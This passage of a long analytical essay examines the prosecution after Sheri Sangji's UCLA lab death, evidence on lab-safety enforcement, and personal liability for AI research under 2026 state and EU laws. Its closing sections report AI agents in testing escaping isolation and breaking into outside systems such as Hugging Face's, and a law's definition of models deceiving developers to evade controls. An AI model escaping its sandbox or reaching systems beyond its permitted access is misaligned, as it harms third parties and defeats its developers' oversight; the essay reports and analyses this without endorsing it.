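Missing lab coats fell from 7 per 100 laboratory groups in 2010 to about 1 per 100 in 2011. Prosecutors filed the charges four days before the end of 2011, so the charges can't explain that drop. The overall rate fell by another two-thirds in 2012, and the charges may have contributed. But inspectors also made four times as many visits that year, some to laboratories they had already seen, and frequent inspection alone would produce much of the improvement.

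There are no figures from unannounced visits before 2010, so the study cannot compare these results with habits before the fire. Wheatley's estimate that about a fifth of people in chemistry went without coats suggests that much of the improvement had happened by late 2010. This comparison is rough because he estimated the share of people in one department, while the study counts violations per laboratory group across the campus.

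In the study, about 85 to 95 percent of laboratories still needed another inspection after 30 days in each year from 2010 to 2012, often because their standard operating procedures were missing or inadequate. The share needing a return visit within 48 hours fell from 38 percent to 27 percent.

Attendance at training classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, with each person counted once for every class they took. The total had been below 500 a year until 2006, so some of the growth came before the fire.

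UCLA classed missing training and missing standard operating procedures as "non-serious" findings, with 30 days to correct them, reasoning that they would not injure anyone directly. This is odd because Sangji's poor technique contributed to her death at least as much as her lack of a coat, and good training was the best way to correct it. Withholding keys until new researchers had taken the general class partly addressed the lack of training, but that class did not teach them how to transfer tert-butyllithium.

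The same study shows that a safety office can have strong leverage without threatening anyone with prison. In radiation safety, fewer than 5 percent of laboratories needed a 48-hour return visit. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to a long-established safety culture and cite the federal rules on radiation. That culture probably arose partly because scientists need permission to use radioactive material, and the safety office can stop their research by withdrawing that permission.

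### How an inspection report could become a threat

Personal liability could add to these powers because a charge of willfulness depends heavily on what the PI knew. A PI's claim that he never noticed someone working without a lab coat is much less plausible after an inspector has sent him a dated report about it.

If the inspector returns and finds the same problem, the safety office has two documents to show that the PI knew and did nothing. If an employee then dies because of the hazard, a prosecutor can show both to a jury. The safety officer needs no special authority to create this record. She has to describe the hazard clearly, keep a copy of the report and tell the PI what it could be used to prove.

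Most of this sequence occurred in Harran's case, where Wheatley's report supported a citation and later a felony count for failing to correct hazards. Kevin Reed's *People v. Harran* (2019) also lists uncorrected findings from earlier inspections among the issues relevant to the prosecution. Reed was UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs during the case.

The final step, in which a safety officer uses the threat of prosecution to make a PI act, is mostly an inference. Universities did tell scientists about the legal risk. Gibson and colleagues write that UCLA's new training gave PIs a clearer understanding of their "responsibility as well as liability" for the people in their laboratories. Five days after Harran's settlement, the University of Illinois safety office told its own laboratories in *Lessons from UCLA* (2014) that the charges had included failure to correct unsafe conditions.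 But these were general warnings, and neither document describes an inspector warning a particular professor about an uncorrected hazard, or a professor complying because of such a warning.

The threat of prosecution is probably weak on an ordinary day, because very few missing lab coats lead to the death or lasting injury that the felony requires. California's workplace law also protects employees. Kemsley notes that Cal/OSHA investigated because Sangji was an employee and not a graduate student, so a PI whose group was mostly unpaid students would have less to fear.

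The threat of personal liability also depends on clear rules. Harran's best answer to the October report was that, according to Roberts, the inspector had said coats were optional. A PI at UCLA could not give that answer once the university had made coats compulsory. Although UCLA opposed the charges against Harran, the rules it wrote in 2009 and 2010 made the threat more credible.

#### Harran's request under the new rules

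In November 2008 Harran asked by e-mail to postpone the follow-up, and Wheatley agreed. Under the system Gibson and colleagues describe, Wheatley would have had much less freedom to agree.

Wheatley would have had to treat people handling hazardous substances without coats as an immediate danger, so they would have had to put coats on or stop work during the inspection. The solvents would have counted as a serious hazard, requiring a return visit after 48 hours. Harran had a better excuse for the solvents, but his group could probably have moved some of them out, as it did on the evening of the fire. The missing safety documents would have had a 30-day deadline. Wheatley would then have had to return around early December and every 30 days until the group had corrected everything.

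All of this follows from the office's own rules and requires no threat of prosecution. Personal liability would mainly change how a careful safety officer answered the e-mail. An officer who understood how much Wheatley's reply had helped Harran's defense would postpone only particular items in the report, set a date for each and require precautions in the meantime. She could also tell the PI that if someone were hurt before then, the report would show that he had known about the hazard.

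This would plausibly have led Sangji to wear a lab coat, although nobody can be sure she would have kept it on during a holiday week, when the building was nearly empty. It would have done less to improve her technique. An inspector would have asked for a written procedure for tert-butyllithium and a record of her training, but Harran could have shown the manufacturer's bulletin and named Hurley as the person who trained her. Somebody who knew the chemistry would have had to watch her work to discover that her needle was too short.

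### How safety staff win compliance without threats

Sociologists who have observed safety officers at work put much less weight on punishment. In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied a university that was introducing a new system for managing laboratory safety. They argue that no laboratory ever matches the written rules exactly, and that the most effective staff accept this gap and keep it within safe limits. These staff talked openly about the gap, asked questions well beyond their own jobs, combined different people's accounts of a problem and worked out practical compromises. Huising and Silbey call this "relational regulation".

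Huising's *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015) compares two groups of safety specialists at a university. One kept doing menial jobs in the laboratories, while the other passed them on to others. The first group came to know the researchers and their work, and won their willing cooperation more easily. This fits what went wrong at UCLA, where Wheatley was in laboratories every day without knowing what experiments people were doing.

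Garry Gray and Silbey, in *Governing Inside the Organization* (2014), found that people in the same organization could see a regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their own expertise and authority and how regularly they dealt with the regulator. Professors have a great deal of expertise and authority, and before the fire they met their inspectors about once a year, so they had little reason to see them as allies. Joelle Evans and Silbey, in *Co-Opting Regulation* (2022), describe professionals who keep control by choosing when to invoke legal rules and when to rely on expert knowledge. By the same logic, a safety officer might gain more leverage from the felony law by rarely mentioning it.

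As part of UCLA's reforms, the safety office hired inspectors who had done research, offered templates for standard operating procedures and helped laboratories correct many problems during inspections. Researchers had reacted to the new rules in early 2009 with "skepticism and resistance", but in the office's own surveys for 2011 and 2012, laboratories rated its inspections between 4 and 4.5 out of 5.

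Faculty elsewhere were already worried that UCLA would rely too much on policing. Rick Danheiser, a chemistry professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Kemsley in 2009 that UCLA should avoid turning researchers and safety officers into adversaries. His department had asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to help write the rules they would have to follow, and faculty and students on its safety committee took part in unannounced inspections twice a year. At Stanford, Robert Waymouth heard about Sangji's death and, more than two years before the charges, began requiring his group to write a risk assessment for any reaction using tert-butyllithium and discuss it with a second person.

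Reed reached a similar conclusion. In his 2019 slides he calls the safety office's enforcement "inadequate" and argues that enforcement has to come from academic leaders. He had defended the university throughout the case, so he had an interest in presenting safety as a cultural matter rather than a criminal one. But UCLA's experience supports him here, since the safety office gained much of its authority from the chancellor.

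Good relationships alone are not enough, however. Peck reminded professors about lab coats "again and again" for years and could not make them listen. His office lacked the close knowledge of laboratories that Huising and Silbey describe, but it also had no way to compel a professor who ignored it. A professor is more likely to accept help from an inspector who can stop the experiment if necessary.

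### What fear might do to a laboratory

The main objection to personal liability is that frightened professors will protect themselves instead of their staff. They may produce documents nobody reads, hide problems from inspectors, or give the dangerous duties to someone else.

Some evidence supports the worry about documents. Tom Welton, the head of chemistry at Imperial College London, told Kemsley how British universities came to use written risk assessments. About 20 years earlier, an explosion had badly injured a graduate student at the University of Sussex. The national safety regulator prosecuted the university, which pleaded guilty and paid a fine. Welton said the first risk assessments were "much like some kind of legal record" in case somebody sued. Over time they became a simple table printed in the laboratory notebook, opposite the experimental notes, and he now thought they made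 people consider the risks. Defensive paperwork can therefore become useful, though in this case it took years and the defendant was an institution.

UCLA's paperwork had an earlier, unintended benefit, as several researchers threw away hazardous chemicals they no longer used rather than write procedures for them.

Concealment would do more harm, because a safety officer depends on people telling her about accidents and near misses. But people at UCLA were failing to report problems long before any prosecution, and Cal/OSHA cited the university for not reporting Matthew Graf's burns in 2007. In 2012, inspectors were still finding laboratory rooms that PIs had not entered in the online record, which could have been concealment or neglect. Anna Davis, a chemist at Dow Chemical, told Kemsley that people there got into trouble for being lax about safety but were not afraid to discuss an accident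 if they had honestly tried to follow the rules. Her experience suggests that strict consequences and openness can coexist, at least where people can tell an honest mistake from indifference, though a felony charge might make scientists less sure of that distinction.

The objection is most convincing when applied to delegation, because the law may encourage PIs to delegate. Harran's assumption that Hurley would teach Sangji the transfer was one of his better defenses. If he had watched her, seen the short needle and the overfull syringe, and let her continue, the case against him would have been much stronger. A cynical PI could conclude that it is safer to have a senior researcher do the training and never ask how it went. Delegation can also weaken ordinary inspections. Andrew Lech, a graduate student in chemistry at UCLA, told Beck that senior members of a group often answered the inspector's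 questions, so the others learned less.

UCLA's new rules make it harder for a PI to claim he assumed somebody had trained a newcomer. The laboratory supervisor or a qualified senior member must train each newcomer in the hazards of that laboratory's own work and keep a record, which the inspector checks for. If the record is missing, the PI receives a report saying so and can no longer make that claim. He can still make it if the training was recorded but poor.

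## Whether the prosecution made laboratories safer

Most of the improvement UCLA recorded in its laboratories came before the charges. If the prosecution prevented any injuries, it probably did so at universities that had not already had a death, a fine and a new safety committee. Craig Hum, the prosecutor, had hoped for this when he said the case would deter practices common in many laboratories.

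### What would show an effect

The most direct test would compare injuries per hour of laboratory work before and after December 2011, both in California and in states where no prosecutor had charged a professor. The records for such a study do not exist. Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, found no researcher, university, regulator or professional body that had counted a year's accidents in academic laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal counterpart of Cal/OSHA, receives accident reports but had never analyzed them as a whole, and its rules do not cover every university or everyone who works in one.

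Researchers found only one proper study of several institutions, which covers 574 accidents at 13 Colorado institutions from 1966 to 1984. Four-fifths of the accidents happened in teaching laboratories, and many involved techniques chemists have since abandoned, such as sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth.

Deaths are harder to overlook, but there are too few of them to show a trend. Ménard and Trant report that the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates chemical accidents, had listed 120 accidents in academic research laboratories since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. With so few deaths in almost two decades, even a halving of the death rate could be due to chance.

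Indirect measures have other weaknesses. Researchers who know they should wear lab coats may exaggerate how often they do. Ménard and Trant complain that nobody had checked such claims by observation. They overlook UCLA's unannounced inspections, though these covered only one university. Inspection findings depend on what the inspectors look for. Near-miss reports are the most ambiguous, because a fall in their number after a prosecution could mean that laboratories had become safer or that people had stopped reporting near misses.

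Even with good data, it would be hard to tell whether the prosecution caused any improvement, because universities usually change several things at once. A joint safety program by the University of Minnesota and Dow Chemical combined laboratory tours, posters, e-mails, a cleanup week and training for safety officers. Ménard and Trant point out that nobody can tell which part of such a program worked. The same problem applies to a university that hired inspectors, rewrote its rules and learned of Harran's prosecution in the same few years.

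### What researchers said about their laboratories

The largest survey from the period came out of UCLA's reforms. In 2012 the Center for Laboratory Safety and BioRAFT, a company that sells safety compliance software, commissioned a questionnaire. About 2,400 scientists answered it, mostly in the United States and Britain. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, a reprint of Nature's January 2013 report, gives the early results. Some 86 percent thought their laboratories were safe places to work, although just under half had been injured and 30 percent had seen at least one injury that needed medical attention. Only 60 percent had received training on the specific hazards they worked with.

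The survey shows how little the Harran case had changed a year after the charges. Only about a quarter of American scientists used their organization's approved form to assess the risks of an experiment, and more than half said they assessed risk "informally". Almost two-thirds of British scientists used such a form, which their national safety regulator requires, though a completed form is weak evidence of a safer experiment. Britain seems to have achieved the higher rate mainly by placing a duty on institutions and, judging by Tom Welton's account of the change, without threatening individual professors with prison.

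Professors and their staff also described their laboratories differently. Around 40 percent of junior scientists said people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26 percent of senior scientists. Some professors evidently did not know what happened when they were out of the room, which limits how much threatening them can improve safety.

These results are only rough. The organizers e-mailed people registered on Nature's website and asked research leaders to pass the questionnaire on, so people with strong views about safety may have been more likely to reply. Lou DiBerardinis, the head of health and safety at MIT, called the survey "a baseline study", but it can't serve as a baseline for measuring the prosecution's effect because the charges came before it. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Lab Safety 2012 Published Topline* gives an overview of the results, while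 the center and BioRAFT kept the raw data for further analysis.

Imke Schröder of the center and her colleagues later analyzed the American answers. UCLA's announcement of their study, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015), gives the number of people in each group. Ménard and Trant report what share of each group said they consistently wore protective equipment.

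| | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

Only 18 percent of academic researchers also assessed risks before an experiment, against 43 percent of those in industry. The study's answers describe American universities in 2012, soon after the charges, and don't show whether the gap was narrowing. The gap does suggest that fear of prosecution is not the main reason for industry's better habits, because the same felony law covers companies and universities in California. Companies can also dismiss managers who ignore safety, while universities rarely dismiss professors for it.

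Schröder and colleagues found that 72 percent of junior academic researchers whose PI did not actively support safety reported seeing or suffering three or more major injuries, compared with 36 percent of those whose PI actively checked that people were working safely. Prosecution might therefore prevent injuries if it made PIs check more often. *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, also cites a report that lists limited oversight by PIs among the three main contributors to academic accidents.

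But both percentages seem far too high, given that only 30 percent of people in the full survey had seen even one major injury. They may describe only the people who had, and UCLA's announcement does not explain the difference. Schröder warned that the relationship was "not necessarily causal". People who have seen several bad accidents may also judge their professor more harshly.

#### Ten years after Sangji's death

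Opinions differed on how much had changed by the end of the decade. Chemistry World's *Lab safety challenges persist 10 years after Sheri Sangji’s death* called the case a watershed that had improved American laboratory safety, though with worrying gaps. Ménard and Trant found "no evidence of sweeping, fundamental changes" in how academic chemistry approached safety.

Both judgments can be right, because organizations had changed their rules but no one had measured whether chemists worked differently. The American Chemical Society adopted safety as a core value, and from 2017 it required experimental papers in its journals to warn of hazards "as appropriate". An earlier study that Ménard and Trant cite searched chemistry papers for 11 hazardous compounds, including tert-butyllithium. It found 107 mentions, but only one article gave any caution. Ménard and Trant had seen no follow-up showing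 whether authors followed the new requirement.

Their verdict describes the evidence fairly, but it does not show that the prosecution failed. Injuries across American chemistry departments could have fallen moderately without the change appearing in any of the studies they reviewed.

### Whether the threat stayed credible

Professors had reason to take the threat of prosecution seriously only if they thought a prosecutor might act again. It is unclear whether any other American professor has faced criminal charges over a laboratory accident since Harran. Ménard and Trant knew of no principal investigator who had lost a job or funding because of a poor safety record, which makes a felony conviction before 2020 unlikely. A less publicized charge, or a later one, is harder to rule out.

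The 2016 explosion at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa was an obvious occasion for another case. On 16 March Thea Ekins-Coward, a visiting postdoctoral researcher from Britain, was mixing hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide to feed bacteria when the gases exploded. She lost part of her right arm. The university asked the Center for Laboratory Safety to investigate independently. Chemistry World reported that the center traced the explosion to a static discharge and that the damage came to nearly $1 million.

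Hawaii's workplace safety regulator first cited the university for 15 violations, with fines of up to $115,500. In October the two sides agreed on nine violations and $69,300, Chemistry World reported. The regulator complained, among other things, that the university had not inspected its laboratories periodically. By then more than seven years had passed since Sangji's death and almost two since Harran's settlement, so the publicity had not been enough to get a large research university to take even this basic precaution.

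Ekins-Coward sued the university, her supervisor and others. Her lawyers argued that she had received unsafe equipment and that requests for safety training had gone unanswered, according to Chemistry World. The university denied liability, saying that she was an employee and that workers' compensation limited what she could claim. The case was settled after nine years, according to a television report reprinted in Chemjobber's *Thea Ekins-Coward receives $6.7 million dollar settlement from University of Hawaii-Manoa* (2025). Her lawyers put the settlement at £5 million, or $6.73 million, in an announcement published in Hawai'i Free Press' *UH Grad Student $6.7M Settlement in 2016 Lab Explosion* (2025).

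The payment was about 97 times the regulator's reduced fine. A payment of this size gives a university a strong financial reason to improve safety, but it reached Ekins-Coward too late to serve as a prompt warning, and its effect on an individual professor depends on who pays. Sangji's death fell under California's felony law because she was an employee, whereas the University of Hawaii argued that Ekins-Coward was an employee in order to limit its liability.

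Workplace deaths outside universities also rarely lead to a criminal case, although California has been an exception. More than a third of the cases Cal/OSHA sent to prosecutors between 2001 and 2011 led to charges, according to the Center for Public Integrity. At the federal level, a Common Dreams account of the Trump administration's record, which quotes the AFL-CIO, the main U.S. union federation, lists "zero criminal referrals" for workplace safety violations. In 2024, 5,070 workers died of injuries on the job, according to Ohio AFL-CIO's *55 Years After OSHA Opened Its Doors, Trump Administration Attacks Workers’ Rights*, published in April 2026.

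Federal inspections are rare too. Maine AFL-CIO's *55 Years After OSHA Opened Its Doors, Trump Administration Attacks Workers’ Rights* calculates that OSHA has enough inspectors to visit each workplace once every 191 years. The AFL-CIO campaigns for stronger enforcement and opposes the administration's policies. Its figures have little bearing on California, which runs its own agency, but they suggest that a professor in a state under federal enforcement has little reason to expect an inspection, let alone a prosecution.

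A rational professor would therefore consider the risk of prison very small, and the lenient outcome of Harran's case weakened the threat further. But people don't always judge risks by their probability, and a chemist may remember a colleague's arrest warrant far better than how rare such warrants are.

### Prosecutions in France and China

Higher Ed Dive, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that Harran's was believed to be the first criminal case to arise from an academic laboratory accident. This could be true only of the United States, because Britain's regulator had prosecuted the University of Sussex decades earlier, and a French court had convicted a laboratory scientist more than a year before prosecutors charged Harran.

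The French case followed an explosion at the national chemistry school in Mulhouse on 24 March 2006. Ethylene leaked from a gas cylinder and exploded, killing a professor and seriously injuring an 18-year-old trainee. *Investigation and Analysis of an Explosion in a Research Laboratory* (2014) describes a fire that burned for about five hours. According to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents, prosecutors brought charges of involuntary manslaughter and causing injury against a scientist who was also injured in the explosion. On 25 November 2010 the court in Mulhouse gave him an 18-month suspended prison sentence and fined him €8,000.

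Unlike Harran, the scientist was convicted, but his prison sentence was suspended, so he too would serve no time unless he broke the terms of the suspension. According to ARIA, which adds a question mark, somebody may have failed to reseal the cylinder. If the court convicted him for leaving it open, he was punished for his own act, and other professors could learn little from the case about their liability for poor training or supervision.

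China's best-known case is closer to Harran's. On 26 December 2018, three graduate students died at Beijing Jiaotong University while working on a wastewater treatment project. They were mixing magnesium powder with phosphoric acid, which produces hydrogen. According to China Daily, friction between metal parts in the mixer made a spark that ignited the hydrogen, and the magnesium dust then exploded. The Beijing municipal government assembled investigators from agencies including the police, the fire service and the education authorities. It noted that the university was running the project jointly with a company.

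The investigation was much harsher on the project's director than Cal/OSHA's citations had been on Harran. According to a summary by Nanyang Institute of Technology, the director broke the rules by running the experiment, illegally stored large amounts of hazardous chemicals, and went ahead although he knew of the danger and had not told people about it. The laboratory's manager had not carried out proper safety patrols, found the chemicals or stopped the experiment. Police opened a criminal investigation into both. It is unclear whether a court convicted either one.

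*Twelve University Officials Punished for Deadly Lab Explosion* (Han, 2019) reported that the Chinese authorities also imposed administrative penalties on 12 officials, including the university's president and its Communist Party chief. In the UCLA case, prosecutors charged the professor and the university as an organization, but none of its leaders or safety staff. A president who could lose his job has a more personal reason to support a safety office than one whose university pays a fine. The Chinese approach also exposed the laboratory's manager to punishment, which might encourage such managers to confront a professor, but it would be unfair to punish a manager who had no real power to stop the work.

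Beijing Jiaotong University's *北京交通大学实验室技术安全管理责任追究办法* (2024) sets out how the university holds people accountable for laboratory safety. Everyone who uses or manages a laboratory is responsible for it, and the university considers violations when it assesses staff and departments. The rules prioritize education over punishment. The university still handled most violations through ordinary management six years after a disaster that led to criminal investigations.

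Other Chinese cases have ended in compensation. The Taiyuan University of Technology safety notice *东华大学实验室爆炸案一审宣判* describes a 2016 explosion at Donghua University in Shanghai that blinded a student in one eye and badly damaged the other. In December 2020 a court found Donghua grossly negligent and ordered it to pay him about 1.62 million yuan.

These cases show that scientists can face criminal prosecution in very different legal systems, but none comes with injury figures from before and after the prosecution, so they can't be used to judge whether prosecution works better abroad.

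### What publicity can do without a prosecution

The best evidence on deterrence in workplace safety concerns press releases. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's policy of having regional offices announce fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000 to the local news media and trade publications. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff are usually much alike, so Johnson could compare what happened around each group and attribute the difference to the publicity.

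Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after an OSHA press release about one workplace, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, as well as fewer injuries. An inspection reduced later violations by 48 percent, but only at the workplace inspected. Because one press release reached many employers, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single release did.

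Johnson's study is much stronger evidence than anything available on laboratories, and it makes it plausible that Harran's case changed behavior elsewhere. The case was in the news from 2009 to 2018, and chemists everywhere could recognize the practices involved. But Johnson's result also weakens the argument for felony charges, because the employers in his study improved after reading about a fine. Cal/OSHA's first fine against UCLA, $31,875, would have been too small for a press release under the federal cutoff, but newspapers covered it because Sangji had died. Robert Waymouth at Stanford changed his group's rules after hearing about her death, long before prosecutors filed charges.

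In Johnson's study, employers improved after bad publicity only where unions were strong, probably because the publicity helped organized workers make demands. Sangji belonged to a union, and its safety director pressed for more after the Regents' settlement. A doctoral student who needs a reference from the professor is in a weaker position. If the same mechanism applies in laboratories, news of a prosecution would do the most good where junior researchers have someone to bargain for them.

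The comparison with press releases is uncertain because Johnson studied workplaces rather than professors, and most of the effect he measured was local. Harran's case was unusual enough to attract far more attention than a press release. Prosecutors also took almost three years to file charges and then spent years in court, whereas a regulator can announce a fine at almost no cost.

### Blame and the reporting of accidents

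Prosecution could do harm if it makes people hide accidents, because safety offices then can't learn from them. Studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed found that between 25 and 38 percent of laboratory staff had had an accident or injury that they did not report to their supervisor. Ménard and Trant argue that universities often blame the injured person, so researchers come to see investigations as punishment and report less. They cite Sangji, whom many accounts criticized for not using the emergency shower, although the two colleagues who helped her didn't think of it either.

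The argument against blaming injured workers is a good one, but it applies less neatly to prosecuting a supervisor. Charging the professor moves blame away from the junior person who made the mistake, who may then feel safer reporting it. The professor, however, has a reason to discourage written reports of near misses, because a report could later prove that he knew of the hazard. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

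But voluntary correction had already failed at UCLA. Peck's reminders about lab coats had achieved little. More openness alone would not have helped, because the safety office already had a report on Matthew Graf's burns.

UCLA's failure is a stronger argument for enforcement in general than for felony charges. Before Sangji died, the university had never tried compulsory lab coats, short deadlines or a credible threat to close laboratories. Violations fell after it adopted these measures, though it might never have done so without a death and an investigation.

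The felony also gives professors a reason not to ask what their staff are doing, and the 2012 survey suggests that many already knew less than their staff about who was working alone. California also has a lesser offense that covers negligence. It carries less stigma, but it would be easier to prove in a case like Harran's and would give professors less reason to avoid asking.

Neal Langerman, who testified against Harran, proposed penalties that wouldn't require a prosecutor. Universities and funding agencies would consider a professor's safety record when deciding on promotion, tenure, laboratory resources and grants. Ménard and Trant found no sign that anyone had adopted the idea. Such penalties could influence more professors than the threat of prosecution, because nearly all professors want grants and few expect to be arrested. But Langerman would count accident reports in the record,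 which would give professors even more reason to hide accidents. Unannounced inspections would be a fairer basis, because hiding an injury wouldn't improve the result.

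## Who can be held personally liable for AI research in 2026

Patrick Harran faced a possible prison sentence because section 6425 of California's Labor Code covers supervisors as well as employers. As of December 2026, none of the main AI safety statutes has a similar provision for an AI research lead, meaning a person who directs a team that trains or tests AI models and decides how that work is done. These statutes impose duties on companies, and their penalties are civil. Older, general laws are more likely to apply to an individual, but most require an intent that a researcher whose model misbehaved probably did not have.

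### The AI safety statutes

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

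Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against developers above the revenue threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just over the threshold.

New York's version is the RAISE Act, and the governor signed its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The duties in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are much like California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. From 1 January 2027, New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

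Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, becoming the third state to pass such a law and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The House vote was 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The law's penalties match New York's.

Newsom signed two more California bills on 9 September 2026, both about the people who check AI systems. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to hire one, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs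 McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* nevertheless presents the law as California leading on the assessment of AI risks.

The other act, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 anyone who wants to sell an audit of compliance with the state's AI laws must register first.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

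| Law | Whom it can penalize | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| SB 813 (California) | Designated verification organizations | Loss of designation | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | January 2029 |
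| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027; risk plans and audits from 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | August 2026 |

None of these provisions creates a crime. In December 2026 only SB 53 and Article 101 were in force against developers.

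### Where the statutes mention individuals

A prosecutor might argue that a researcher is a frontier developer, which all three states define as a "person" who has trained a frontier model. Under the New York and Illinois acts, a person can be an individual. But the main penalties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A salaried employee is not an affiliate of the company, because an affiliate must control the company or be controlled by it. A founder with a controlling stake who had personally trained a model might conceivably qualify, though no legislature seems to have intended that.

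Of the three, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to naming a responsible manager. Its annual audit must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff who carry out its safety plan. An auditor could report that nobody was really in charge, or that the person in charge could not stop a training run. UCLA's safety office would have done badly in such an audit. But the company would still bear the penalty for any violation.

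Illinois and New York also require large developers to give the state the names of three contacts who will answer the government's questions. Neither act makes these contacts responsible for the company's conduct.

Oddly, auditors have more personal obligations and more to lose under the Illinois and California laws than the researchers who run dangerous experiments. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results. In California, a registered auditor, who can be an individual, must give the developer a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the rules. Auditors who break the rules there can lose the right to audit.

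California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or their superiors, and employees can sue over retaliation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. A director who had read such a report would find it hard to claim ignorance later, just as Harran would have after Wheatley's inspection.

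These laws mostly don't cover university researchers. New York's RAISE Act exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI, and few universities could afford to train a frontier model anyway. A professor in Harran's position would therefore face less risk under the act than a company would.

### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that draws on NBC News, says that roughly 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other models, applications or software packages. The known victims are therefore Hugging Face and the customers who owned that data, and nobody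 has reported a physical injury.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. It said the incident had not affected customer data or commercial services, and that it had since isolated its tests better and increased monitoring. In September it disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

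The Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to review its own tests. In late July it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). Anthropic found these cases by looking for them, so other developers may have had similar incidents without noticing. In Australia, an AI agent under test entered a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and parliament looked into it.

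#### The official inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest. He opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the state sued in November. *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes his statement that developers that fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable".

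In the complaint, prosecutors allege that OpenAI knowingly tested risky models in an insecure environment, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety measures. They say OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) also reports the figure of 80. The suit is civil, and no court has ruled on the allegations. SGGP describes a case against the company and mentions no individual defendant.

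SB 53 may be of limited use in such a case. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A data breach at one company is far below that. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the breach. The act better fits the allegations that OpenAI misled the public or ignored warnings, if its statements concerned catastrophic risk or it failed to follow its published plan.

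In September Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, and an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach probably didn't prompt it. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware.

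By December 2026 there was no public report of criminal charges against anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic over the breaches. French prosecutors have opened a criminal inquiry into the social network X over matters including sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by its chatbot Grok, which was already in public use. In February 2026 they searched X's Paris offices and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for voluntary interviews.

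### Computer-crime law

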